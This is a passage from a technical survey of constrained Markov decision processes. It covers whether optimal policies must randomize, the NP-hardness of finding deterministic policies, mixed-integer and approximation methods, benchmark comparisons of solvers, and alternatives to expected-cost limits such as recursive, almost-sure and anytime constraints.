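Drawing a new policy during the run solves this problem if the system has only one recurrent class and keeps returning to the state where the policies differ. The long-run frequency then meets the budget with probability one. But a decision-maker who draws again at every return to that state is randomizing state by state, and has to change the probabilities. In the stay-or-exit example, the chance of staying changes from 1/11 back to 1/2.

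## The case for requiring a deterministic policy

Some people would accept less reward to avoid random decisions. Schmalz and Trevizan report that aviation regulations may not permit randomized policies, that random decisions in medicine can raise ethical problems, and that agents in a team are hard to coordinate when they act at random. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári adds that a website operator who randomly chooses what each customer sees will face questions of accountability, whose seriousness depends on what outsiders can check.

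Requiring a deterministic policy increases computing time and reduces reward. The linear program for randomized policies can be solved quickly because its feasible set is convex. Deterministic policies are separate points in that set, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Tours and knapsacks

Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows of such a method. The proof shows that the task includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network of one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

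*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* spells out the construction. Each of the N towns becomes a state, and each road out of a town becomes an action that leads to the next town with certainty. The decision-maker starts in town A and earns 1 on every departure from A and nothing elsewhere. A deterministic stationary policy picks one road in each town, so it fixes the whole route. If the route never returns to A, the discounted total is 1. If it first returns after m steps, it repeats the same loop forever and earns

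1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1−γᵐ).

Such a loop cannot pass through any town twice. The policy would take the same road out of that town the second time and circle there without ever getting back to A. So m is at most N, and it equals N only if the loop visits every town. Since 1/(1−γᵐ) falls as m grows, a total of exactly

1/(1−γᴺ)

is possible only for a full tour. Two constraints, one from above and one from below, force the total to this value. Anyone who could quickly tell whether some deterministic policy meets both could also tell whether the network has a tour.

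With four towns and γ = 1/2, the required total is 16/15. A loop of three steps earns 8/7, a loop of two steps earns 4/3, and a route that never returns earns 1. Now suppose that the only road from A goes to B, that B has roads to A and C, and that C and D lead only to each other. This network has no tour, and its deterministic policies earn 4/3 or 1. But a decision-maker who returns from B to A with probability 1/4 at each visit earns

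1/(1 − 1/4 × 1/4) = 16/15.

Randomized policies can therefore meet both constraints even when no tour exists, so a fast method for finding such policies does not help find tours.

One constraint is enough to make the optimization hard. If we keep the lower limit and minimize the total subject to it, the minimum is 1/(1−γᴺ) exactly when a tour exists. Feinberg also showed that when a problem combines several discount factors, finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard even if the policy may randomize.

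The tour argument applies only to stationary policies, because a policy with memory could pass through B twice and still return to A after N steps. The knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry, shows that memory does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a repair worker gets a call from one of three sites, each with probability 1/3, and can accept or refuse the job.

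| Site | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 |

The expected cost can be at most 8/3, so the costs of the jobs the worker would accept can total at most 8. The best deterministic policy accepts sites 2 and 3 and earns 14/3. With many sites, choosing the best set is the knapsack problem. Memory does not help because the worker decides only once.

If the worker may randomize, the items become divisible. Dolgov and Durfee (2006), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, point out that this version can be solved in polynomial time. The worker accepts jobs in decreasing order of reward per unit of cost until the allowance runs out. Here, the worker always accepts site 1 and accepts site 2 with probability 3/4, for an expected reward of 14.25/3. The worker randomizes at only one site, as the theorem on randomized states implies.

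The best deterministic policy refuses the job at site 1, which this randomized policy always accepts. Removing the randomized policy's one random choice, at site 2, does not produce the best deterministic policy, because always refusing the job there leaves only site 1 and a reward of 9/3, and always accepting it breaks the limit. So even when the optimal policy randomizes only a little, the best deterministic policy may not be close to it.

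### The mixed-integer program

An NP-hard problem can still be manageable at moderate sizes. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, turned the search into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such programs. Theirs keeps the occupancy measure x, the flow equations and the cost limits, and adds a variable Δ(s,a) for each state and action:

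Σ_a Δ(s,a) ≤ 1 for every state s,

x(s,a) ≤ M Δ(s,a) for every s and a,

Δ(s,a) equals 0 or 1.

The first line permits at most one action in each state, and the second forces x to be zero for all other actions. M is a constant large enough not to limit x for the permitted action.

Solvers usually begin by ignoring the whole-number requirement and then split the problem into cases. For the van with a fuel limit of 0.4, this first gives the randomized optimum, which earns 2.6 and randomizes when the van is late. The solver therefore splits on what the driver does when late. If the driver must always hurry then, the van uses at least 0.8 units of fuel, so no policy meets the limit. If the driver must never hurry then, the best reward is 2.2, but the policy randomizes when the van is on time. Splitting again leaves "always hurry when on time", which uses 4 units and breaks the limit, and "never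 hurry", which earns 2 and is the answer. The solver can skip any case whose best randomized reward is no higher than that of a deterministic policy it has already found. Even so, the number of cases grows exponentially in the worst case.

With discounting, M is easy to choose, because 1/(1−γ), the sum of the entries of x, is always large enough. Dolgov and Durfee use the same fact in a related program for allocating equipment among agents. A value that is too small can give a wrong answer without warning. With M = 1.5, the van's program has no solution, because a driver who never hurries makes a discounted total of two on-time legs and two late ones, and both counts exceed M. The operator would wrongly conclude that no deterministic policy meets the limit.

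Without discounting, a process that ends on reaching a goal may pass through a state any number of times first. In Schmalz and Trevizan's two-state example, the decision-maker can go from the first state straight to the goal or make a detour to the second state and back. For any y, a randomized policy can make the detour y times on average and still reach the goal with certainty. Dolgov and Durfee's general method finds M by maximizing the sum of the entries of x under the flow equations, but here that sum is unbounded. The only deterministic policy that reaches the goal goes there directly, so M = 1 would be enough.

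Schmalz and Trevizan prove a bound that covers every deterministic policy certain to reach the goal. If p is the smallest positive transition probability and n is the number of states other than goals, such a policy takes any given action in any given state at most

p⁻ⁿ

times on average. The bound is exact for a chain of n states where each step succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads back to the start. With p = 1/2 and 20 states, reaching the goal is like tossing 20 heads in a row, which takes 1,048,576 attempts on average.

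A constant of that size may let the policy randomize after all, because solvers accept small rounding errors in the whole-number variables. If Δ(s,a) is one millionth instead of zero and M is a million, the second constraint allows x(s,a) to be as large as 1.

Schmalz and Trevizan offer two remedies. The first is to start with a small M and multiply it by a fixed factor until the program has a solution. If this solution has cost U and every action has cost at least g, then an optimal policy takes at most U/g actions on average, so the solver can run once more with M = U/g. This procedure never stops if no deterministic policy meets the limits. The second remedy avoids M by declaring the entries of x for each state as a set in which at most one variable may be nonzero, a feature many solvers support.

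### Two solvers and five kinds of problem

The full program has variables for every state and action, which is too many for large problems. Schmalz and Trevizan's algorithm, i2-dual-det, builds the program gradually. It begins with the starting state and uses optimistic estimates of the cost of continuing from unexamined states. In each round it finds the best deterministic policy for the part built so far, then adds the unexamined states that this policy can reach. Once the policy reaches no unexamined states, it is optimal. Most of the intermediate programs need only rough solutions. In trials on 45 instances, the versions that used rough solutions solved between 39 and 45, while the others solved 23.

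They compared it with LAny, which Hong and Williams published in 2023. LAny first searches for the best penalty weights on the limited quantities, as the Lagrangian methods for randomized policies do. It then lists deterministic policies in order of their penalized cost. It keeps the lowest-cost policy that meets the limits, and stops when no policy further down the list could have a lower cost.

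How well this works depends on the limits, which Schmalz and Trevizan sort into three kinds. Limits are trivial if the best policy without them already complies. They are linearisable if some choice of penalty weights has an optimal policy that complies, even if another complying policy is better. All other limits are "interesting". A single limit is always linearisable when some deterministic policy can meet it, because a large enough penalty makes the decision-maker use as little of the limited quantity as possible. Two limits may not be linearisable even when a deterministic policy meets both. If the medium route from A to B took 4.8 units of time instead of 4, it would still comply, but for every pair of penalty weights on fuel and time, the slow or the fast route would be better than the medium one.

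The experiments covered five families of problems:

- A drone brings one survivor to safety on limited fuel.
- Lifts carry passengers, with limits on each passenger's waiting and travel times.
- A robot stacks blocks that may explode, with a limit on how many it destroys.
- A printer has unreliable components, with limits on cost and on the probability of failure.
- A car crosses a road network and has an even chance of a flat tyre on every leg.

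Each solver ran on 30 instances of every problem, with one processor core, 4 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per instance. The table gives the number of instances solved and, in brackets, the mean time in seconds for those. The columns for the full program and i2-dual-det use the version without M.

| Problem | Limits | Full program | LAny | i2-dual-det |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 5 × 5 grid | Linearisable | 0 | 30 (229) | 0 |
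| Two lifts, three passengers, two of them hidden | Mostly trivial | 30 (276) | 29 (125) | 0 |
| One lift, four passengers | All three kinds | 30 (10) | 10 (14) | 30 (69) |
| Printer, one unreliable component, no effective limits | Trivial | 0 | 30 (21) | 0 |
| Same printer, no failures allowed, cost limit of 1 | Not trivial | 0 | 0 | 30 (17) |
| Car, shorter trip, four limits | Linearisable, many ties | 30 (583) | 0 | 30 (45) |
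| Car, longest trip, six limits | Linearisable, many ties | 0 | 0 | 28 (1282) |

LAny is better when the limits hardly matter or penalties handle them well, and i2-dual-det is better when the limits conflict. The difference is clearest in the two printer rows, where each solver solves all 30 instances of one row and none of the other. In one of the block problems, lowering the permitted average number of destroyed blocks from 0.20 to 0.17 raised LAny's mean time from 0.2 to 839 seconds and i2-dual-det's from 1.6 to 17 seconds.

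The car problems are hard for LAny because, at suitable penalties, many policies tie for the lowest penalized cost. The ties arise because the driver can pick up a spare tyre in several ways that differ only in which limited quantity they use. Most of the tied policies use too much of some quantity, and the solver is likely to return one of these, so LAny has to work through a long list before it finds a policy that complies.

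LAny also has difficulty showing that no solution exists. Schmalz and Trevizan made a three-block problem impossible by tightening its limit. The new algorithm detected this within a second, while LAny had tried 3,000 policies after half an hour without settling the question. However, LAny often finds a good policy long before it can prove that the policy is the best. It found a complying policy for every instance of all four drone problems, and the costs of these policies were on average within 1.5 percent of a proven lower bound.

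These problems are small by practical standards. Two of the three methods could not handle even a 5 × 5 grid with one fuel limit, and the full program did well only on the lifts and the shorter car trips.

### Approximation in polynomial time

Someone who needs a guarantee on running time can settle for a nearly optimal policy. McMahan gives a method that finds one in polynomial time for problems with a fixed number of steps H and a single cost limit. Its policies are deterministic but may depend on the past.

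Ordinary backward calculation fails because whether the cost limit allows an action in one state depends on the costs the policy incurs in others. The repair worker cannot decide about site 1 without knowing the decisions for sites 2 and 3. McMahan avoids this by minimizing the cost of earning a required reward, rather than maximizing reward within a cost limit.

The first step adds a demand v to the state, meaning the expected reward that the policy still has to earn from that point on. In state s with demand v, the decision-maker chooses an action a and also sets a demand v(s′) for each possible next state. These must satisfy

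r(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ≥ v.

Let C(s,v) be the lowest expected cost at which the decision-maker can meet demand v from state s, with a separate function C for each step. Working backwards, one computes

C(s,v) = min [ c(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) C(s′,v(s′)) ],

where the minimum is over all permitted choices of an action and demands. After the last step, C is zero if v is zero or less and infinite otherwise. The best reward within a budget B is the largest v for which the cost from the starting state is at most B.

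The second step avoids checking every way to divide a demand among the next states. With ten possible demands and 20 next states, there are 10²⁰ combinations, so McMahan handles the next states one at a time and tracks only the running total. For the repair worker, we can leave out the common factor of 1/3 and list the lowest-cost way to reach each total reward.

| Sites considered | Total reward and its lowest cost |
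|---|---|
| 1 | 0 costs 0, 9 costs 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 costs 0, 7 costs 4, 9 costs 5, 16 costs 9 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 costs 0, 7 costs 4, 9 costs 5, 14 costs 8, 16 costs 9, 23 costs 13 |

The largest total that costs at most 8 is 14, which is the deterministic optimum found above.

The third step is rounding. With 30 sites there can be a billion different totals, so the table may still grow exponentially. McMahan rounds every demand and every running total down to a multiple of

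δ = ε / (H(S+1) + 1),

where S is the number of states and ε is the loss of reward that the user will accept. Each of the H steps loses at most (S+1)δ, and rounding the initial demand loses at most another δ, so the whole loss is at most ε.

The method puts demands for reward in the state, instead of allowances for cost, so that it can round rewards and leave costs exact. Rounding an allowance up could produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit, whereas rounding a demand down only makes it easier to meet, so the policy found costs no more than the best deterministic one. If any deterministic policy meets the limit, the method returns one that fully meets it and earns within ε of the best reward. Otherwise, it correctly reports that no such policy exists.

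The running time of an improved version grows no faster than

H⁵ S⁴ A r² / ε²,

where A is the number of actions and r the largest size of any reward. Halving ε multiplies this bound by four. For rewards that are never negative, another form of rounding guarantees at least a share 1 − ε of the best reward, and its running time depends only on the logarithm of the range of rewards. McMahan describes the question as having been open for nearly 25 years, since Feinberg's proof of NP-hardness. But the bound is high for practical use. With ten steps, ten states, two actions, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula already gives 200 billion.

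Allowing memory also improves the deterministic optimum. The demand records the relevant history, so the decision-maker can act differently on two visits to the same state. A van driver who hurries when late on the second and third legs, and never again, uses 0.375 units of fuel and earns 2 + 1.5 × 0.375 = 2.5625. Counting legs therefore recovers most of the 0.6 units of reward that a deterministic stationary policy loses. McMahan's method extends to discounted problems like this one by ignoring everything after a distant step, provided that actions that add nothing to the constrained total are always available from then on, as driving normally is for the van.

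The same steps work for any cost that one can calculate backwards in time and, within each step, one next state at a time. Expected-cost limits meet this condition, and so do almost-sure limits, which apply to the total cost of every possible episode. For almost-sure limits, the formula for C uses a maximum over the next states instead of a weighted average. Anytime limits, which require the running total to stay within the budget at every moment of every episode, also meet the condition.

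McMahan's guarantee does not extend to two limits at once, or to chance constraints, which cap the probability of exceeding a budget. Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time approximation is possible in these cases unless every NP problem can be solved in polynomial time. Suppose, for example, that the costs of the repair worker's accepted jobs must total at most 8 and also at least 8. The worker then has to find a set of jobs whose costs add up to exactly 8, and with many sites this is another NP-hard problem, subset sum. Accepting a lower reward does not help, because finding any policy that meets both limits is already hard.

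McMahan leaves open whether special cases with several limits allow an efficient approximation. Until someone finds such cases, a designer who needs a deterministic policy under several limits must either use an exact search, which may take exponential time, or accept a policy that slightly exceeds a limit.

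## The case for replacing the limit on expected cost

A decision-maker can use the randomized optimum, draw one policy at the start, or insist on a deterministic policy, but all three responses keep the limit on expected cost. A fourth view is that the limit itself is the problem. When a limit applies only to an average seen from the start, low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones, and tossing a coin is one way to produce both. On this view, the coin toss results from a poorly chosen limit, which should be replaced with one that still applies once the decision-maker knows how things have turned out.

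### A plan that is optimal only at the start

Without cost limits, a policy that is optimal from the starting state is also optimal from every state it can reach. This is Bellman's principle of optimality. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) showed that under a limit on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate this principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces Haviv's example with its numbers.

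The process starts in state x. With probability 1/2 it enters chain 1, a group of states that it never leaves, and otherwise it moves to state y. There the decision-maker chooses between action a, which leads to chain 2, and action b, which leads to chain 3. Some states are bad, and the expected share of time in bad states may be at most 0.125. Chain 1 earns nothing and spends 0.2 of the time in bad states. Chain 2 earns 10 per step and chain 3 earns 20, with 0.1 of the time in bad states. Choosing b gives an expected share of

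0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15,

which is too high, so the decision-maker has to choose a. But someone who started in y could choose b, because 0.1 is below the limit. On reaching y, the decision-maker knows that the process will never enter chain 1, yet chain 1 still decides the choice.

Chong and colleagues reply that a form of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit changes as the process runs. Chain 1 uses more than its share, so the limit at y becomes 0.05 instead of 0.125, and a is optimal under that limit. They admit that this may not satisfy Haviv, because the limit at y then depends on events that can no longer happen.

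The adjustment can also make a limit absurdly loose. In another of their examples, a person wants to be broke for at most 30 percent of the time on average. Someone who doesn't win the lottery and lives carefully is broke for 20 percent of the time. If the chance of winning is ε, the limit for a winner becomes

0.3 + 0.1 × (1 − ε)/ε.

When ε is 1/8 or less, this is at least 1, so a winner can squander everything and remain broke. A winner can do so because winning is so rare that a winner's actions hardly change the average, not because of the winner's wealth.

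Haviv proposes a sample-path limit, which requires the long-run share of time spent in bad states to stay within the bound with probability one. A policy that complies from the start then also complies from every state it can reach. In Haviv's example, however, no policy complies, because half of all runs enter chain 1 and spend 0.2 of the time in bad states. Chong and colleagues would apply the limit only to what the decision-maker controls. If it applies to chains 2 and 3 but not to chain 1, action b is optimal from both x and y. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead resolves the example by tracking the risk that remains at each stage.

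### The rover in the cave

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) found the same fault in problems where the decision-maker cannot observe the state directly. In its example, a rover has to cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability 1/2, and driving over rocks damages the wheels, at a cost of 10. A sensor reports whether A is rocky and is right 80 percent of the time. The expected cost may be at most 5.

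Suppose the rover heads for A and enters it whatever the sensor shows. Its expected cost is

after a "rocky" reading: 0.8 × 10 = 8,

after a "clear" reading: 0.2 × 10 = 2,

seen from the start: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

The plan meets the limit exactly. In a simplified version of the problem, it is optimal and earns 12, while committing to B from the start earns 10 at the same cost of 5. So in half of all runs, the rover learns that A will probably wreck its wheels and drives in anyway, even though it could still switch to B and stay within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

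The optimal plan contains no random choice, so an operator who bans randomized policies and changes nothing else still gets a rover that drives onto the rocks. Ho and colleagues stress that the fault lies in how the problem is formulated, and that restricting the solution to deterministic policies does not fix it. Their objection applies to the previous view as well as to randomizing.

Planning again after the sensor reading does not solve the problem either. With a fresh limit of 5, the rover would switch to B after a "rocky" reading, but by then it would have lost the higher reward for choosing B at once. In experiments by Ho and colleagues, a rover that replanned earned 6.12 on average, compared with the 10 it would have earned by choosing B at once.

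### A limit that applies after every step

Ho and colleagues replace the single limit with recursive limits, which apply after every history that can occur. For a history h of t steps, let W(h) be the expected discounted cost of the steps already taken, and V(h) the expected discounted cost from then on. With d as the original limit, the policy must satisfy

W(h) + γᵗ V(h) ≤ d

for every such h. W(h) counts each past step at the cost the rover expected when it took that step. Entering A after a "clear" reading therefore counts as 2, even if the rover then hits rocks. Entering A after a "rocky" reading counts as 8 and breaks the limit, so the best permitted plan in the simplified problem is to commit to B.

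One can also define an allowance D(h) for each history h, starting at d. After an action with expected cost c, the allowance becomes (D(h) − c)/γ. The expected cost from each history onward must stay within that history's allowance.

If any policy meets the recursive limits, some deterministic policy is optimal. To see why, suppose an optimal policy randomizes between two actions after history h. Let a be one of them and c its expected cost. Every history that can follow a has an allowance of (D(h) − c)/γ, and the policy has to respect it there, because these histories really occur. If the rover always took a after h, its expected cost from h on would therefore be at most

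c + γ × (D(h) − c)/γ = D(h).

So always taking a complies at h, and the same calculation, carried back step by step, shows that it complies at all earlier histories too. The same is true of the other action. The reward of the random choice is a weighted average of the rewards of the two actions, so one of them is at least as good as the random choice, and the rover can take it every time. Repeating this after every history removes all random choices. The argument fails with a single limit at the start, because that limit doesn't require each outcome of the coin toss to comply on its own.

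Ho and colleagues tested their algorithm, ARCS, against CGCP, an existing method for expected-cost limits, and a version of CGCP that replans after each step. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the allowance fell below zero, which never happened with ARCS.

| Problem | Limit | CGCP | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 5 | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 |
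| Two doors, one hiding a tiger | 3 | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, 4 × 4 grid | 1 | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, 5 × 5 grid | 1 | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, 7 × 7 grid | 1 | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 |
| Larger cave with three tunnels | 1 | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 |

CGCP was designed to meet only the limit at the start, so it is failing a standard it was not designed to meet. Its failures still show that the rover's behaviour is common and not confined to one contrived example. In the larger cave, CGCP sent the rover into tunnel A in 51 percent of runs even when the sensor reported rocks there.

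The reward is lower under the recursive limits, by anywhere from 2 percent on the 5 × 5 grid to 39 percent on the 7 × 7 grid. Part of the difference may come from the search, since ARCS had only 300 seconds. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit high enough that it had no effect, ARCS guaranteed a reward of only 15.3 on the 5 × 5 grid after 1,000 seconds, while CGCP guaranteed 24.0. ARCS may also fail to terminate on some problems.

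### Limits on every episode

When the decision-maker observes the state and knows the cost of each action, W(h) is the cost incurred so far. The recursive limit is then an almost-sure limit, which every possible episode has to meet. As an episode goes on, the discounted cost still to come approaches zero, so the total cost must stay within d. Conversely, if the total cost of every episode stays within d, so does the average total over any set of continuations.

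Almost-sure limits would force the traveller with three routes to take the medium one, because every slow or fast trip breaks a limit.

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study anytime limits, under which the running total must never exceed the budget. They point out that a car cannot run on fuel that is expected later. Refuelling is a negative cost in their model, so a trip could end within budget even if the car ran out of fuel on the way. Only an anytime limit rules this out. If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so anytime and almost-sure limits are the same.

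Under either limit, a good decision depends on how much of the budget is left, which the original state does not include. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, therefore adds the cost incurred so far to the state and assigns an infinite loss to any total above the limit. This turns the problem into an ordinary one without limits, and under mild continuity conditions some deterministic policy is optimal. The policy's action depends on the time, the original state and the cost incurred so far.

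The van shows how this works. Suppose each round ends with probability 1/4 after each leg, and the driver may hurry at most once per round. The enlarged state records whether the van is on time and whether the driver has already hurried. Once the driver has hurried, an on-time van is worth 2 and a late van is worth nothing. A late driver who can still hurry should do so, which is worth 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. For an on-time driver who can still hurry, driving normally is worth V, where

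V = 1 + 3/4 × (2/3 × V + 1/3 × 1.5), and hence V = 2.75.

Hurrying at once would be worth only 1 + 3/4 × 2 = 2.5. The driver should therefore hurry on the first late leg and never again. Under this rule, the driver's action varies between late legs but is fixed in each enlarged state.

Piunovskiy solves a similar problem for a server that can work at normal or high speed and turns customers away while it is busy. High speed costs extra, and total spending on it must almost surely stay within a budget. The only optimal policy is to use high speed whenever the server is busy until the budget runs out. If the limit applies to expected spending instead, a version of this problem has many optimal policies.

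Reinforcement learning researchers use the same technique. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reviews several such methods, including Sauté RL, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) applies the technique to agents built on language models. The text each agent reads at each turn includes the remaining budget, and the trained agents also adapt to budgets absent from training.

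A deterministic optimum can be hard to find. The number of possible cumulative costs can double with every step, and the enlarged state has to distinguish them all. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard, again by reduction from the knapsack problem, with one item to pack or leave at each step. Allowing random choices makes the problem easier under an expected-cost limit, but not here, because every set of items that could result from those choices has to fit. With two budgets, even finding a policy that complies with both is NP-hard.

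McMahan and Zhu avoid this by rounding costs down to multiples of a small unit, which reduces the number of totals. If no single cost is too large, the method runs in polynomial time. The resulting policy earns at least the optimal reward but may exceed the budget slightly. In their tests, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the rounded one handled 100 steps in two seconds with a permitted excess of 10 percent. A user who cannot accept any excess can shrink the budget beforehand, but even a small reduction can sharply lower the best achievable reward. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends this kind of approximation to a broad class of limits, including chance constraints.

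### Stricter limits that leave room for a coin toss

Randomizing can still improve a policy when the limit applies after every history. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) require that whenever the process reaches a state s, the expected discounted cost from then on is at most θ(s), calculated as if the process were starting there.

Suppose the decision-maker has one choice left and the threshold is 1/2. A risky action earns 1 and costs 1, while a safe action earns and costs nothing. Tossing a fair coin between them complies and earns 1/2 on average, while the only deterministic choice that complies, the safe action, earns nothing. If the coin selects the risky action, the next limit doesn't count its cost, which has already been incurred. A recursive limit of 1/2 would count that cost and forbid the toss.

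Memory can also increase the achievable reward under Gan and Mandal's limits. In one example, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability and then moves to a shared third state, where an action earns 1 and costs 1. One starting state has a threshold of 0, and the other two states have thresholds of 1. A stationary policy can never take the rewarding action, because it would also take it after starting in the state with threshold 0. A policy that uses memory of the starting state can take the action only after the other start, which gives an expected reward of γ/2.

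Gan and Mandal prove that even approximating the best stationary policy is NP-hard. For policies with memory, they give a polynomial-time method that comes within any chosen error of the best reward and exceeds the limits by at most another chosen error. The method computes the achievable pairs of future reward and future cost for each state. The policy then needs to store only its current target pair, which it uses to calculate the probabilities of its next action.

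Optimal policies may still need to randomize under Haviv's sample-path limits. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, note that for some classes of problems, a limit on the long-run average in each run is equivalent to a limit on the expected average. This holds when the system can remain forever in only one group of states, because a stationary policy then has the same long-run average in every run, with probability one. The robot that must divide its time among three regions can still toss a coin at each move, because the tosses average out within a run. For general models, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) shows that if any policy meets a sample-path limit, stationary policies can come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

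Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, consider problems where the transition probabilities are uncertain and the total of some utility has to reach a threshold. An imagined opponent picks the worst plausible probabilities at every step. The paper's per-step limits require that, at every point the process can reach, the utility collected so far plus the worst-case expected remainder meets the threshold. This is equivalent to reaching the threshold on every path the opponent can bring about, and Ganguly and Ghosh prove that randomizing cannot then raise the worst-case reward. Mixing an unsafe action with a safe one so that their average meets the threshold does not satisfy these limits, because when the unsafe action comes up, the opponent can lead the process to a point where the limit fails at the next step.

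The need to randomize also depends on the attitude to risk. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, can measure the average of the highest half of outcomes. Suppose one option always gives 2, and a gamble gives 4 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The highest half averages 2 for each of them. Choosing the gamble with probability 2/3 gives 4 with probability 1/6 and 2 with probability 1/3, so the highest half now averages

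(1/6 × 4 + 1/3 × 2) / (1/2) = 8/3.

Randomizing helps if the numbers are rewards and the decision-maker wants the best half to be as high as possible. If they are costs and the decision-maker wants the worst half to be as low as possible, choosing either option alone is optimal and randomizing is worse.

The reason lies in a formula for the CVaR of an outcome X at level α:

CVaR = min over y of { y + E[max(X − y, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

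For a fixed y, this is an ordinary expectation, and some deterministic policy optimizes it. Someone who minimizes tail costs can choose y and the policy together, so a deterministic policy is enough. For someone who maximizes, y takes the worst value for them after the policy is fixed, and randomizing can protect against that. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* proves that the maximizer may have to randomize. It credits Bäuerle and Ott with the 2011 proof that a deterministic policy on an enlarged state minimizes the CVaR of discounted costs.

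This result concerns CVaR as an objective. A limit on CVaR, evaluated at the start, can still make randomizing worthwhile. If the average of the worst half of costs must be at most 1/2, the decision-maker can take the risky action in the example above with probability 1/4 and earn 1/4, whereas never taking it earns nothing.

### When the average is what matters

Defenders of expected-cost limits reply that the stricter limits often rule out too much. Piunovskiy suggests that researchers paid less attention to almost-sure limits because "frequently" no policy can satisfy them. Any harmful event outside the decision-maker's control can have this effect, as chain 1 does in Haviv's example. In the cave, a limit of 5 on actual damage would forbid tunnel A even after a "clear" reading, because rocks would still be possible, and a better sensor would not help unless it were perfect. Ho and colleagues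 chose to limit expected cost after each history to avoid being this cautious, but their solution helps only where the state is uncertain. Once the rover can see the rocks, the recursive limit is as strict as an almost-sure one.

Applying the van's limit of 0.4 hurried legs to every round, rather than to the average, lowers the reward from 2.6 to 2. A driver cannot hurry for 0.4 of a leg, so an almost-sure limit of 0.4 means never hurrying. Allowing one hurried leg in each round raises the reward to 2.75, but half of all rounds then include one, so the average of 0.5 exceeds the original limit.

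Ganguly and Ghosh use their strict per-step limits only as a benchmark. Their own algorithm averages over the actions at each step, so its policy may randomize between two actions. In one of their examples, the strict version earns 0 and the averaged version earns 1/2. They add that when the imagined opponent can send the process to any state, a single state with too little utility makes the strict limits impossible to meet.

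Also, some limits really are averages. The harm from a factory's carbon emissions depends on the total over many days and many factories, so a day of high emissions does no extra damage if other days offset it. Similarly, if a thousand copies of the process in Haviv's example ran side by side and a regulator capped their combined share of bad time at 0.125, choosing b in every process that reaches y would bring the share to about 0.15 and break the cap. The decision-maker in y would then have good reason to take the processes that entered chain 1 into account, because they actually occur and count toward the same cap.

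Whether a yearly budget calls for an expected-cost limit or an almost-sure limit depends on what counts as an episode. For a company that makes thousands of deliveries a year, an expected-cost limit on each delivery keeps total spending close to plan, and a strict limit on every delivery would waste money. If the episode is the whole year, an expected-cost limit would permit overspending in some years as long as other years make up for it. A company that cannot borrow therefore needs an almost-sure limit on the year, even if an expected-cost limit is enough for each delivery.

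## When a deterministic policy loses nothing

The four views differ partly over how much reward one gives up by refusing to randomize. In a finite problem, the best deterministic stationary policy can give up almost the entire difference in reward between the best and worst policies. In many other problems the loss is zero, because the decision-maker can mix actions without randomizing. A decision-maker who keeps count can vary the action over time, and one who observes finely graded states can vary it from state to state.

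### Taking turns

Suppose the delivery van runs forever, the driver can hurry only when late, and fuel use may average at most 0.2 units per leg in the long run. An on-time spell lasts three legs on average. A driver who hurries on every late leg uses one unit of fuel every four legs, which is too much. A driver who never hurries eventually falls behind, stays late, and earns nothing from then on. The best randomized policy hurries with probability 1/2 on each late leg, so a late spell lasts two legs on average.

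| Policy | Fuel per leg | Reward per leg |
|---|---|---|
| Never hurry | 0 | 0 |
| Hurry on every late leg | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Hurry with probability 1/2 on each late leg | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Hurry on every second late leg | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The last driver does as well as one who randomizes, without tossing a coin. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that every finite unichain problem with a single limit on a long-run average has an optimal round-robin policy of this kind.

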